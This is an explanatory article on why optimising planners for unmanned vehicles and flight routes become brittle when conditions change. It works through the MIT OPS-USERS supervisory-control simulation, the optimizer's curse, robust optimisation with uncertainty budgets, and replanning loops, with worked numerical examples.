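# Why automated planners are brittle under uncertainty, and what human supervisors do about it

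## What an automated planner and its supervisor each do

An automated planner is software that searches for the route, schedule or task assignment with the best score under a given model of the world. Car navigation is an everyday example, and other planners route aircraft, schedule contacts with satellites or divide work among teams of unmanned vehicles. Planners compute much faster than people, which in simulations has let one person supervise several vehicles at once. The supervisor sets goals for the planner, reviews its plans and intervenes. Engineers often describe planners as brittle, meaning they perform well in the conditions their designers modelled and much worse outside them.

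A simulated mission from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows on a small scale how a plan can stop fitting the situation. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes the mission, in which one person supervised four unmanned vehicles for twenty minutes and the orders changed every five. The first orders were to cover as much ground as possible, treat tracking as a low priority and destroy nothing. At minute ten, a text message told the supervisor to make close tracking of every target the first priority, saving fuel the second and destroying hostile targets the third. One version of the planner scored plans with a fixed formula that rewarded including many tasks, especially high-priority ones, and keeping switching times between vehicles short. The formula had no term for saving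 fuel. The message also went only to the supervisor, so it did not change the planner's inputs, and a plan made for the old orders could keep its high score. The supervisor had to notice the mismatch and turn the new orders into something the planner could use, such as a higher priority for a target or a new search task.

### What goes into a plan and what comes out

A planner starts from the present state: the position and fuel level of each vehicle, say, and the last known position of each target. It also needs a list of possible actions. In the MIT simulation these are searching an area, tracking a target, attacking a target and refuelling. Constraints rule out some combinations, because a boat cannot cross land and every vehicle must return to base before its fuel runs out. A forecast fills in what the planner cannot observe, including how the world will change while the plan runs. The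 objective function then gives a score to each plan that the constraints allow. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score(plan) = w₁ · q₁(plan) + w₂ · q₂(plan) + … + wₙ · qₙ(plan)

Each *q* measures one thing the designers care about, and each weight *w* sets how much it counts relative to the others. Suppose plan A tracks 80% of the known targets and covers 30% of the map, while plan B tracks 50% and covers 90%. With a weight of 1 on tracking and 0.1 on coverage, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.59. If the weights are swapped, B scores 0.95 and A scores 0.38, even though the plans and the world are the same. Designers usually fix the quantities and the weights before the mission begins.

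The forecast can be quite elaborate. Cummings, How and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, divide the map into cells and give each cell *i* a probability pᵢ(t) of holding at least one undiscovered target at time *t*. When a vehicle observes a fraction fᵢ(t) of the cell, the planner lowers the probability:

pᵢ(t + 1) = pᵢ(t) · (1 − fᵢ(t))

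A cell's probability drops from 0.2 to 0.1 after a vehicle searches half of it and finds nothing new. Targets also move, so the planner spreads probability into neighbouring cells. The chance that a target crosses from cell *i* to cell *j* in one time step is v · dt / (n · e), where *v* is the target's expected speed, *dt* the length of the step, *n* the number of unobstructed neighbouring cells and *e* the length of the cell's edge in that direction. For a target moving at 10 metres per second in a cell 100 metres wide with four open neighbours, the chance is 2.5% per second for each neighbour.

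Someone has to estimate *v* before the mission, based on the types of target expected. The model also assumes that targets do not react to the vehicles hunting them. It accounts only for uncertainty about targets, and the planner takes the condition of its own vehicles and their success at their tasks as given.

The planner gives each vehicle a list of tasks, with times, and a path to fly or sail. A vehicle with no time to spare takes the quickest path to its next task, found with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. A vehicle with spare time either circles near its last task or searches on the way to the next one, depending on a setting the supervisor chose before the mission. When searching, it compares paths only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path and the planner has to finish once a second. The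 vehicles therefore tend to search near where they already are, and a person looking at the whole map can send them somewhere more promising.

In supervisory control, a person gives goals to an automated system and steps in when needed instead of steering. The amount of authority the person keeps varies. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, sets out a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. At level five, the computer suggests one course of action and carries it out if the person approves.

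### From brittle expert systems to brittle planners

In the 1980s, "brittle" was a complaint about expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) used the word to mean that such programs were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually could not detect their own limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. When used as intended, it scored about as well as experts in the field. But MYCIN had categories for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not for death. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, though the patient would most likely have died long before then.

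Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, likewise attribute brittleness to problems that a program's builders did not foresee. As a remedy, the CYC project set out to give programs a large stock of everyday facts to fall back on, as people fall back on general knowledge when their expertise runs out.

An optimising planner works differently from a set of expert rules, but both depend on a world model written in advance. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) argued that these models are often incomplete and that both kinds of tool can become brittle in situations their designers did not anticipate. They took up the proposal that engineers should build "cooperative" systems instead of "automated" ones. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) described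 the typical "safety valve" as a person kept in the loop, who has to make up for whatever the designer missed.

Clare and colleagues draw on this work when they write that human management of automated planners "is crucial", because an optimisation algorithm can take into account only the quantifiable variables that its designers judged critical. This differs somewhat from McCarthy's complaint that MYCIN lacked facts about medicine. A planner could have perfect information about every vehicle and target and still choose badly if its formula no longer matched the orders. Clare wrote in his thesis that planners "are unable to" account for unforeseen problems in command and control; the wording in the article two years later is slightly softer, that they "have difficulty" doing so. Both texts present the point as background and cite earlier research for it. The experiment they share compared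 ways for a person to work with the planner and had no condition without a person, so it could not show that the person was necessary.

### The OPS-USERS simulation

Clare's experiment and several others used the same simulation, the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS), where "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any type. MIT researchers developed it with Aurora Flight Sciences, and operators have also used its displays to control small, real air and ground vehicles.

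The supervisor has an unarmed fixed-wing aircraft, an unarmed rotorcraft, an armed fixed-wing aircraft and an unmanned boat. They search an area of land and water for moving targets, and the supervisor isn't told how many there are or where they are. Clare and colleagues used a version with ten targets, a mixture of tanks and boats.

When a target comes within range of a vehicle's sensors, the software alerts the supervisor, who labels it hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a high, medium or low priority. A vehicle then tracks the target intermittently, because continuous tracking would tie the vehicle up. Each time a vehicle finishes a tracking task, it creates another and schedules it according to how fast the uncertainty about the target's position is likely to grow. If the uncertainty grows too large, the planner counts the target as lost and the search for it starts again. For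 a hostile target, the planner also creates an attack task, which only the armed aircraft can carry out, and only after the supervisor has approved the launch. Refuelling needs no attention from the supervisor.

The planning takes place on two levels. At the ground station, a central planner helps the supervisor decide which tasks the team should take on. Software on board the vehicles then settles which vehicle does what. For this the vehicles use the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a kind of auction with two alternating phases:

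1. In task selection, each vehicle picks the set of tasks that brings it the highest reward and places a bid on each. The bid is the amount by which the task would improve the score of that vehicle's own plan.
2. In conflict resolution, neighbouring vehicles exchange plan information, and every contested task goes to the highest bidder.

Suppose that a new target would raise the score of the fixed-wing aircraft's plan from 10 to 14, and that of the rotary-wing aircraft's plan from 8 to 15. They bid these increases, 4 and 7, and the rotary-wing aircraft gets the target even though its original plan had the lower score. The fixed-wing aircraft then selects again from the remaining tasks. The phases repeat until nothing changes. The vehicles need each other's bids to compete for tasks, but not each other's positions, which keeps the messages short. The auction also gives each vehicle a sequence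 of tasks, not just the next one. Cummings and colleagues report that their version could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second.

The algorithm always ends with no two vehicles holding the same task, provided that messages can get from any vehicle to any other, directly or by relay. This does not guarantee that the tasks are worth doing. Because the vehicles decide on board, they can swap tasks among themselves without waiting for the ground station, and can carry on with their plans if they lose contact with it.

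### The supervisor's side of the screen

In OPS-USERS, only the supervisor can identify targets and approve weapon launches. The supervisor also answers text messages from a simulated command center, draws new search areas on the map and decides on new plans. The supervisor cannot give orders to individual vehicles. A supervisor who wants the boat to look behind an island has to create a search task there, and the auction determines which vehicle goes.

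A graph in the corner of the map compares the current plan's score with the predicted score of the planner's latest proposal. When the proposal is better by a set margin, a "replan" button flashes green and an alert sounds. Cummings and colleagues describe a margin of 10%, while Clare and colleagues set it at 5%. Supervisors can also press the button at any time, and they may need to because the planner's own objective function determines what counts as better. In the mission with changing orders, a new order would not by itself trigger the alert under the fixed formula.

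Pressing the button opens the schedule comparison tool, which shows three plans side by side as coloured shapes: the current plan in grey, the planner's proposal in green and a working copy in blue. The upper part of each shape shows how much of the map the vehicles would search, and bars below it show the percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that the plan includes. A fuller shape means a better plan by these measures, so the supervisor can compare plans without reading lists of tasks.

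The working copy starts out identical to the proposal. To change it, the supervisor drags a task the planner left out into a triangle in the middle of the screen, and the planner tries to build a new plan around it. If it succeeds, the blue shape changes to show the effect on everything else. If time, fuel or higher-priority tasks prevent this, the task pops back out. The supervisor can repeat this "what if" query as often as the mission allows, then accept a new plan or cancel and keep the old one. Once the supervisor accepts a plan, the ground station sends the vehicles a list of approved tasks, and the bidding begins.

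Clare divides the work into three roles and rates each from −2 (fully automated) to 2 (fully human). Keeping the process moving gets a 2 because the supervisor decides when to replan and when to stop. Producing plans gets a −1 because the supervisor can only ask the planner to fit in particular tasks. Making the final choice gets a 1 because the automation proposes a solution but cannot veto the supervisor's decision. These ratings apply to the original version of the simulation, in which the supervisor could not change the objective function.

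### Terms for the person's part

Utilisation is the share of mission time in which the supervisor is busy with measurable tasks. In OPS-USERS, these are creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving launches, using the text chat and working in the comparison tool. Someone who spends nine minutes of a twenty-minute mission on them has a utilisation of 45%. Monitoring does not count, so the figure is the same whether that person spent the other eleven minutes studying the map or ignoring it. Utilisation therefore understates mental effort when the hard part of the job is watching.

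Situation awareness is the supervisor's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Mouse clicks can't measure this, so Clare and colleagues used two substitutes. They sent questions about the mission through the chat and counted correct answers. They also sent intelligence about targets labelled unknown and counted how many of those targets the supervisor had found and then correctly relabelled as hostile or friendly. The relabelling score measures only part of situation awareness, namely whether the supervisor read a message and matched it to the right place on the map.

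In mixed-initiative planning, the person and the software both propose and change parts of the plan. Supervisory control does not require this, since a supervisor may only approve or reject finished plans. The "what if" query makes OPS-USERS mixed-initiative to a degree, because the supervisor proposes a task and the planner works out whether it fits and what it would displace. Other systems go further. For example, when there is more work than the available resources can handle, some scheduling tools let the person relax a constraint and see how the schedule would change.

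## Why an optimised plan fails when conditions change

One line is enough to write down a planner's choice:

x* = argmaxₓ Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(x, θ)

This is the earlier weighted sum, with *x* for a candidate plan and *f* in place of *q*. "Argmax" selects the plan with the highest total, *x\**. *θ* (theta) is the planner's estimate of the state of the world, including its forecast. The earlier version left *θ* out, but the planner can't score a plan without assuming something about the world. It also needs *θ* to check the constraints, such as whether a vehicle has enough fuel to get home.

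The plan with the highest score can still be bad. The estimate *θ* can be wrong or out of date, and the weights can stop matching the mission. The formula can also leave out a factor that matters, or the planner can fail to look far enough ahead to count the consequences.

### A route between two storms

Suppose an aircraft can take route A, through a gap between two storms, or route B, around them. Route A takes 60 minutes if the gap stays open and 110 if it closes. Route B takes 70 minutes in any weather. The crew has to commit to one route before take-off.

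A planner that treats the forecast as certain enters "gap open" into *θ*, compares 60 with 70 and picks A. But if the gap closes with probability *p*, the average time for A is

60 · (1 − p) + 110 · p = 60 + 50p

This equals 70 when *p* is 0.2, so B is faster on average whenever the chance of closing is above 20%. A planner that treats the most likely state as certain will keep choosing A until *p* reaches 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it picks the route that is slower on average, even though its forecast of the most likely weather is correct.

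People may be slow to notice the mistake from experience, because most flights seem to confirm the planner's choice. When *p* is 0.4, route A is ten minutes faster than B on six flights out of ten and forty minutes slower on the other four, so the average flight takes 80 minutes on A and 70 on B.

Minimising the average journey time is also sometimes the wrong goal. With *p* at 0.1, route A takes 65 minutes on average, which is faster than B. But if the aircraft is carrying a donor organ that has to arrive within 90 minutes, A has a one-in-ten chance of failing completely, a risk that B avoids.

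### The four causes

In the storm route example, *θ* is misleading because it holds a single value where the decision needs a probability. An estimate can also become outdated, as when the planner uses a forecast issued at six o'clock and the gap closes at seven. Cummings and colleagues had the OPS-USERS planner time its return visits to a tracked target by the target's last known speed. If a tank speeds up after the vehicle has left, the planner schedules the return too late, even if its formula is correct.

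Outdated weights can make a planner choose the wrong route even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose the aircraft is an air ambulance and the planner minimises minutes plus *w* times turbulence. Route A has a turbulence rating of 8 and route B a rating of 2, and the gap is certain to stay open. With *w* at 1, the totals are 68 for A and 72 for B, so the planner picks A. Then the ambulance is sent for a patient with a spinal injury, and the dispatcher would now set *w* at 3. The totals become 84 and 76, so B is the better route, but a planner with *w* fixed at 1 still picks A.

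Clare and colleagues' mission with changing orders has the same structure. Attacks on hostile targets were forbidden at first, then became the third priority, and for the last five minutes the orders were to destroy every hostile target. No single weight on attacks could have suited all three periods.

A missing factor is harder to fix, because there is no weight to adjust. Suppose route A carries a risk of ice on the wings and the formula counts only time and turbulence. Raising the weight on turbulence might happen to send the aircraft along route B today, but it would send the aircraft into the ice on a day when the icy route is the smoother one. Clare and colleagues cite the developers of a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network, who argued that it is difficult to write down a person's complete objective function in advance. People probably don't add up their goals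 in a linear way, and the software lacks some of the information they use. A supervisor might accept the loss of one target but regard the loss of three as a disaster, whereas a formula that counts lost targets gives each loss the same weight.

A short horizon leaves out later consequences that the formula would otherwise count. If the planner adds up delays over only the first twenty minutes of flight and the storms are forty minutes away, the two routes differ only in how directly they set out, so route A looks better. OPS-USERS limits searches to four waypoints, which saves a great deal of computation. With four choices at each waypoint, there are 256 possible paths of four waypoints and 65,536 of eight.

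Suppose a planner looks only four waypoints ahead, every cell near the boat has a 2% chance of holding a target, and a cove six waypoints away has a 30% chance. Every four-waypoint path scores about 8%, so the path towards the cove scores no higher than the others. Cummings and colleagues call such behaviour "myopic".

An investigator could separate the causes of a failed plan by changing one ingredient at a time and running the planner again. If better information about the world produces a good plan, the fault lay in *θ*. If different weights or a longer horizon produce one, the original weights or horizon were at fault. If none of these changes helps, the formula probably lacks a factor. The investigator should use the best information available at the time of the decision, not what became known later. Choosing A with a 10% chance of closure was reasonable for someone who wanted a short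 average flight, even if the gap then closed. A failure can also have several causes, in which case no single change will fix the plan.

### The optimizer's curse

The planner picks the plan with the highest estimated score, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because its score is overestimated. The chosen plan's score is therefore too high on average, even if the scoring method is unbiased for each plan. If the planner picked a plan at random instead, overestimates and underestimates would cancel out over many missions.

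Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their main examples. If three plans are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero, the highest score exceeds the plan's true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess grows with the number of plans, but by less with each added plan, from 0.56 for two plans to 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

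In the proof, S(x\*) is the winning plan's score, V(x\*) is its true value, and *b* is the plan with the highest true value.

1. The winner has the highest score, so S(x\*) is at least S(b).
2. Plan *b* has the highest true value, so V(x\*) is at most V(b).
3. Subtracting one from the other, S(x\*) − V(x\*) is at least S(b) − V(b).
4. Plan *b* is the same plan whatever the errors turn out to be, and its score is unbiased, so S(b) − V(b) averages zero. The winner's excess must therefore average zero or more.

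Equally good plans are the worst case. When one plan is clearly better than the others, it usually wins on merit and its score needs no luck. The 2006 article put numbers on this too, but a fault in the simulation made them too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new ones for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced. The spacing and the overrating are both in standard deviations of the estimation error:

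| Gap between neighbouring plans | Average overrating of the winner | Chance of picking the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article gave an overrating of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. The corrected figures still fall as the gap between the plans grows, but much more slowly, so the curse matters for a wider range of problems than the article suggested.

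The winning plan is overrated less when all plans share the same errors. Suppose two equally good plans each have a score that is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high 75% of the time, and by half a point on average. If both scores always have the same error, the winner's score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is zero. The plans in OPS-USERS all use the same map of target probabilities, so they probably share some errors. In the storm example, the error is not shared, because a wrong forecast about the gap changes the time for route A but not for route B.

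An overrated plan isn't necessarily the wrong plan. Among three equally good plans the winner's score is 0.85 standard deviations too high, but the planner loses nothing by picking it, because the other two are no better. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two problems in the setting of A/B tests, where a company tries out several versions of something and adopts the one that did best. They compare the winner's estimate with two different true values:

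(estimate − winner's true value) − (estimate − best option's true value) = regret

Regret is the difference in value between the best option and the one chosen. If a planner scores a plan at 12, but the plan is really worth 9 and the best alternative is worth 10, the score is 3 too high but the regret is only 1.

In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no method of correcting the estimates was best for every purpose. Choosing the option with the highest uncorrected estimate kept regret lowest wherever the options really differed. That counts against blaming every bad choice on the optimizer's curse. However, the researchers assumed that outcomes vary by the same amount under each option, and a planner often has much better information about some options than others.

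Regret can grow quickly when the estimates differ in quality. Suppose the planner can choose between route B, which always takes 70 minutes, and five unfamiliar routes that each take 75 minutes on average. If its estimates for the five have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, each has a 31% chance of appearing faster than B, and there is an 84% chance that at least one does. The planner will then usually pick a route that is five minutes slower on average than the familiar route B. With ten unfamiliar routes, the chance rises to 97.5%. A faster computer that can compare more routes makes the result worse here, because each extra route adds another chance that an error will make a slower route look faster than B.

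Smith and Winkler's remedy was to mix each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. If the planner estimates 64 minutes for a route, similar routes usually take 80 and the two figures are equally reliable, the adjusted estimate is 72 and B stays ahead. The practical difficulty, Ben-Haim points out, is that somebody has to supply the probability distributions.

The inflated score can also do harm because supervisors use it to decide whether a new plan is worth switching to. In the version of OPS-USERS that Clare and colleagues used, the "replan" button flashes when the predicted gain reaches 5%. Suppose the planner scores the current plan exactly but makes independent errors of 5% in scoring ten new plans that are no better. The highest-scoring new plan will then appear 7.7% better than the current one on average, enough to make the button flash. Cummings and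 colleagues raise the related concern that planners of this kind rank a plan as better even if it improves the score by just 1%, when the people with a stake in the mission might consider the two plans equally good.

### When small errors break the constraints

An error in a constraint can make a plan impossible to carry out, whereas an error in the score only makes the result worse than expected. Optimal plans are especially vulnerable to constraint errors because they tend to use everything the constraints allow. If a vehicle has fuel for 100 minutes and gets points for every target it visits, the highest-scoring plan may return it to base after 99.5 minutes. If a headwind then lengthens the trip by 1%, the vehicle runs out of fuel before it gets back. A plan with a slightly lower score and a 90-minute trip would still have worked.

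Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for this effect in 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known collection of linear programs. In a linear program the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums, and the numbers that multiply the variables are called coefficients. The test went as follows:

1. They solved each problem as given, with a standard commercial solver.
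2. They decided which coefficients to trust. Simple fractions probably reflect the structure of a problem, so they treated these as exact, along with all coefficients in constraints that demand equality. Numbers such as 8.598819 look like measurements or forecasts, and they treated these as uncertain.
3. They changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original solution still met the constraints.

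In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution now broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's required value. The violation was above 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in one of them, PILOT4.

One constraint in PILOT4 shows how such a tiny error can matter so much. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives the constraint's coefficients and the optimal solution. The constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.39. At the optimum, the positive part of the sum is about 104,958 and the negative part about 104,935, which leaves exactly the 23.39 required. If every uncertain coefficient in the negative part is off by 0.1% in the unfavourable direction, that part grows by about 105, and the sum falls short by roughly 450% of the required value.

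The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, so the book also gives results for random errors of up to 0.1%. The solution broke the constraint half the time. The average violation was 125%, and in 18% of cases it was above 150%.

These percentages are large partly because 23.39 is a small difference between two huge numbers, and a shortfall of 105 is only a thousandth of either. Whether that shortfall would ruin an operation depends on what the constraint stands for. If the 23.39 is a safety margin, the shortfall is several times larger than the margin. The test also relied on guesses about which coefficients were uncertain, and in 77 of the 90 problems no constraint failed by more than 50%. It shows that an optimal solution can be this fragile without its score revealing it, but not that most optimal solutions are. The proposed remedy, robust optimisation, allows for the errors before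 solving, and in these problems it worsened the objective by less than 1%.

A plan can fail even when its data match the world perfectly, if nobody can carry it out exactly. The survey *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes the design of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The design consists of 40 numbers, each setting how strongly to amplify the signal from one ring. The antenna should pick up signals from nearly overhead at a level between 0.9 and 1, and as little as possible from lower angles. On paper, the best design kept the unwanted signal to 0.018.

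Real amplifiers are never set exactly. In a simulation of 100 antennas with random errors of at most 0.1% in the settings, the peak unwanted signal was between 97 and 536. The optimal design depended on enormous signals cancelling one another almost perfectly, like the two halves of the PILOT4 constraint. Mathematically, a small error in carrying out the design has the same effect as a small error in the data behind it. A planner for vehicles therefore needs to allow for late arrivals and failed tasks as well as bad forecasts.

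### What the OPS-USERS planner leaves out

OPS-USERS accounts for only part of this, because Cummings and colleagues modelled uncertainty about the targets but not about the vehicles' health or task success.

If the rotorcraft's camera failed without any warning to the planner, the planner would still halve the probability of a target in a cell each time the aircraft flew over half of it. After a pass over the whole cell, the probability would drop to zero. The other vehicles would be unlikely to search those cells, because the planner gives them no reward for searching cells along a teammate's planned path. An area that nobody had searched would look like the most thoroughly searched part of the map, at least until the model of target movement spread some probability back into it.

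Uncertainty about success can also change which task is best. Suppose the armed aircraft can attack a target worth 10 points with a 70% chance of success, or one worth 8 points with a 95% chance. A planner that assumes success compares 10 with 8 and sends the aircraft to the first target, although the second has the higher expected value (7.6 against 7). The storm route had a similar problem, because the planner ignored the chance that its forecast was wrong. The problem is more basic here because the model omits the chance of success entirely. More accurate reports about the targets would not help, so the omission is a missing factor rather than an error in *θ*.

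The design offers some protection after a vehicle is lost. Because no single vehicle plans for the whole team, the others can carry on and bid for the remaining tasks. But this only helps once the loss has happened. A plan that allowed for losses in advance might keep a second vehicle near an important target, or avoid giving one aircraft every task in a remote corner of the map.

The experiments could not show how these omissions affect performance, because the simulations left out the same things. Cummings and colleagues assumed that nothing could destroy the vehicles. Clare and colleagues assumed that the sensors detected every target within range and never raised a false alarm. A planner that relies on working vehicles and cameras performs no worse under those conditions, and the supervisors never had to notice a broken vehicle or plan around one.

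## Robust plans and replanning

Software can prevent or correct some of these failures without a person's help. Before a mission, it can choose a robust plan, which stays acceptable over a stated range of conditions even if another plan would do better under the expected conditions. During the mission, it can replan as new information comes in.

### Planning for the worst case

Robust optimisation replaces the single estimate *θ* with a set of possible values, the uncertainty set. A plan is acceptable only if it meets its constraints for every value in the set. There may be infinitely many values, but the planner only has to deal with the worst one. In the form that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use, applied here to fuel:

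a · x ≤ b for every *a* in U, if and only if max (a · x) over all *a* in U ≤ b

Here *x* is the plan, *a* lists how much fuel each part uses, *b* is the fuel on board and U is the uncertainty set. If the plan works with the highest consumption in the set, it works with every lower one.

The planner can treat the score in the same way and pick the plan whose worst result is best. In the storm-route example, the set contains "gap open" and "gap closed". Route A takes 110 minutes at worst and route B takes 70, so the planner picks B.

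This choice doesn't require anyone to estimate *p*, the chance that the gap closes, which helps when there are no data on it. However, the planner would choose B even if the gap closed on only one flight in a thousand. Route A would then take 60.05 minutes on average, so the crew would lose almost ten minutes per flight to avoid a very rare delay. The plan may fail if a condition occurs that the designers left out of the set, but including every condition they can think of may make the plan too cautious to be useful.

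### The budget of uncertainty

For example, an aircraft might have fuel for 100 minutes and a mission where each task takes four minutes, or five if delayed. A planner that ignores delays schedules 25 tasks. A planner that allows for the worst case schedules only 20, to guard against a delay on every task, which almost never happens if the delays have separate causes.

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a compromise. The designers choose a number Γ (gamma), the budget of uncertainty, which limits how many parameters can take their worst values at once. The constraint becomes:

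Σⱼ āⱼ · xⱼ + (the largest total of âⱼ · |xⱼ| for any Γ parameters) ≤ b

Each parameter has an expected value *ā* and can deviate from it by at most *â*. The constraint covers whichever Γ parameters would do the most damage by deviating, so nobody has to predict which ones will. Setting Γ to zero gives the ordinary constraint, and setting it to the number of parameters gives the full worst case. A linear program remains linear after this change, so standard solvers can still handle it.

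For the aircraft with *n* tasks, the constraint is simply 4n + Γ ≤ 100. The table shows the resulting plans, and how often each would run out of fuel if every task had an independent 20% chance of a delay:

| Budget Γ | Tasks in the plan | Chance of running out of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 24 | 54% |
| 8 | 23 | 2.7% |
| 12 | 22 | 0.006% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% |

The plan with 25 tasks nearly always fails, because a single delay is enough to ruin it. Dropping two tasks reduces the risk of failure to 2.7%, but removing the remaining risk requires dropping three more.

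Bertsimas and Sim also proved a general bound for parameters whose errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. If a constraint has *n* such parameters, a robust plan with budget Γ breaks it with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For 100 parameters, a budget of 30 limits this probability to about 1.1%. Because independent errors mostly cancel out in a long sum, a budget of 300 achieves the same limit for 10,000 parameters, although it covers only 3% of them.

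This advantage disappears when delays share a cause. If the chance of delay is again 20%, but a headwind delays either every task or none, every plan with more than 20 tasks runs out of fuel on one mission in five. Designers who set Γ assuming independent delays would greatly underestimate the risk.

How much a plan loses through protection also depends on the size of the possible errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's robust solutions to the NETLIB problems lost less than 1% of the objective, but they guarded only against tiny errors in the data. In the fuel example, a delay makes a task 25% longer, and full protection reduces the number of tasks by a fifth.

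### The replanning loop

A robust plan gives up some performance on every mission, even when nothing goes wrong. Replanning costs much less when the first plan works, because the vehicles change course only if conditions do. It runs as a loop:

1. The system observes the current state, such as the vehicles' positions and the latest weather.
2. It compares this state with what the plan assumed.
3. It decides whether the difference justifies a change.
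4. It solves the planning problem again, starting from the current state.
5. It sends the new plan to the vehicles, and the loop starts again.

In the original storm-route example, the crew had to commit to a route before take-off. Now let them see the gap closing in time to leave route A, with the diversion bringing the whole flight to 80 minutes. The average time for A becomes

60 · (1 − p) + 80 · p = 60 + 20p

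With the diversion, route A averages 70 minutes, the same as route B, when the probability *p* that the gap closes is 0.5. A is faster on average at any lower *p*. Without the diversion, A was faster only when *p* was below 0.2. At a *p* of 0.4, replanning cuts A's average from 80 minutes to 68. It also ensures that the donor organ arrives within the required 90 minutes, even if the flight is diverted.

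A planner that treats the most likely weather as certain also switches from A to B at 0.5, so its choice is now correct for every value of *p*, although its forecast is no better than before. The switching points match only because of the numbers in this example. If the diversion brought the flight to 90 minutes, A would be better only until *p* reached a third.

The calculation assumes that the crew always detects the change. If they notice the closing gap in time with probability *d*, and otherwise take the full 110 minutes, the average for A is 60 + (50 − 30*d*) · *p* minutes. If *d* is 0.8, A is better only when *p* is below about 0.38. The organ can also arrive late again, which happens on 2% of flights when the gap has a 10% chance of closing.

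If a false alarm convinces the crew that the gap is closing, they divert, and a 60-minute flight takes 80 minutes. A more sensitive detector may catch more real closures but also cause more needless diversions.

The other assumption is that the aircraft can still divert or turn back. An aircraft with 70 minutes of fuel can fly route A in good weather but can't complete the diversion. A warning also doesn't help once the aircraft is too far into the gap to turn around. Replanning is limited to the options that earlier decisions left open, so the first plan has to preserve some.

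A third route shows why planners may fail to do this. Route C runs between the other two for a while, so the crew can wait longer before choosing a side. It takes 62 minutes if the gap stays open and 72 if it closes. A planner that assumes a single forecast never picks C, because A is faster if the gap stays open (60 minutes) and B is faster if it closes (70). But C takes 62 + 10p minutes on average, which is faster than A with its diversion when *p* is above 0.2 and faster than B when *p* is below 0.8. The planner has to account for the crew's later decision when it scores the first one to find this advantage.

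### Fast enough, and known to every vehicle

The loop also has to finish before its information goes out of date. *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, 2009) timed the loop for the consensus-based bundle algorithm, the auction that OPS-USERS uses. They simulated one to eight aircraft over a map of Baghdad with 50 stationary targets. Planning and displaying the routes took less than three seconds in every trial. At their simulated speed of 36 metres per second, the aircraft moved about 100 metres in that time.

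Part of this speed comes from accepting plans that may not be optimal. The auction guarantees only half of the best possible score, although it reached about 93% in earlier tests. Bertuccelli and colleagues also saved time by running the auction as if vehicles could fly straight to their targets, then adding detours around obstacles. With seven aircraft, 16 targets and eight obstacles, this took 2.4 seconds on average and 4.7 at most. The shortcut works when obstacles are small compared with the length of the routes. Otherwise, an aircraft can win a task because it is close in a straight line, then have to fly a long way round to reach it.

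The researchers also tested continuous replanning against moving targets. They took GPS recordings of 40 cars driving around Lubbock, Texas, transferred them to the map of Baghdad and sent the planner new positions every ten seconds. The planner kept up with the updates, and the aircraft's immediate routes did not change much between them. However, the simulation left out errors in the targets' positions and breaks in communication, both of which make replanning harder.

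A new plan helps only if it reaches the vehicles that need it. If a drone changes its route while out of radio contact, a ground vehicle may continue to plan around the old one. *Iterative Motion Planning in Multi-agent Systems with Opportunistic Communication under Disturbance* (2025) deals with teams whose members can exchange plans only when they happen to be in contact. It gives mathematical conditions for keeping their plans consistent and for completing the task despite a disturbance. Whether the team can complete the task depends on how much disturbance the vehicles can recover from. A task-assignment experiment with aerial and ground vehicles supported the results.

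*Dynamic Task Assignment of Multiple Heterogeneous Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Based on Consensus* (2025) also applies the auction, in this case to disaster areas. The aircraft survey an area and confirm what they find, using Bayesian estimation to revise uncertain information as observations arrive. A robust extension of the algorithm handles tasks that have deadlines or need several aircraft. The evidence comes from sample runs of a single type of mission, which can show that the method works there but provide little evidence of how it would cope with other disturbances.

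### Starting again or repairing the plan

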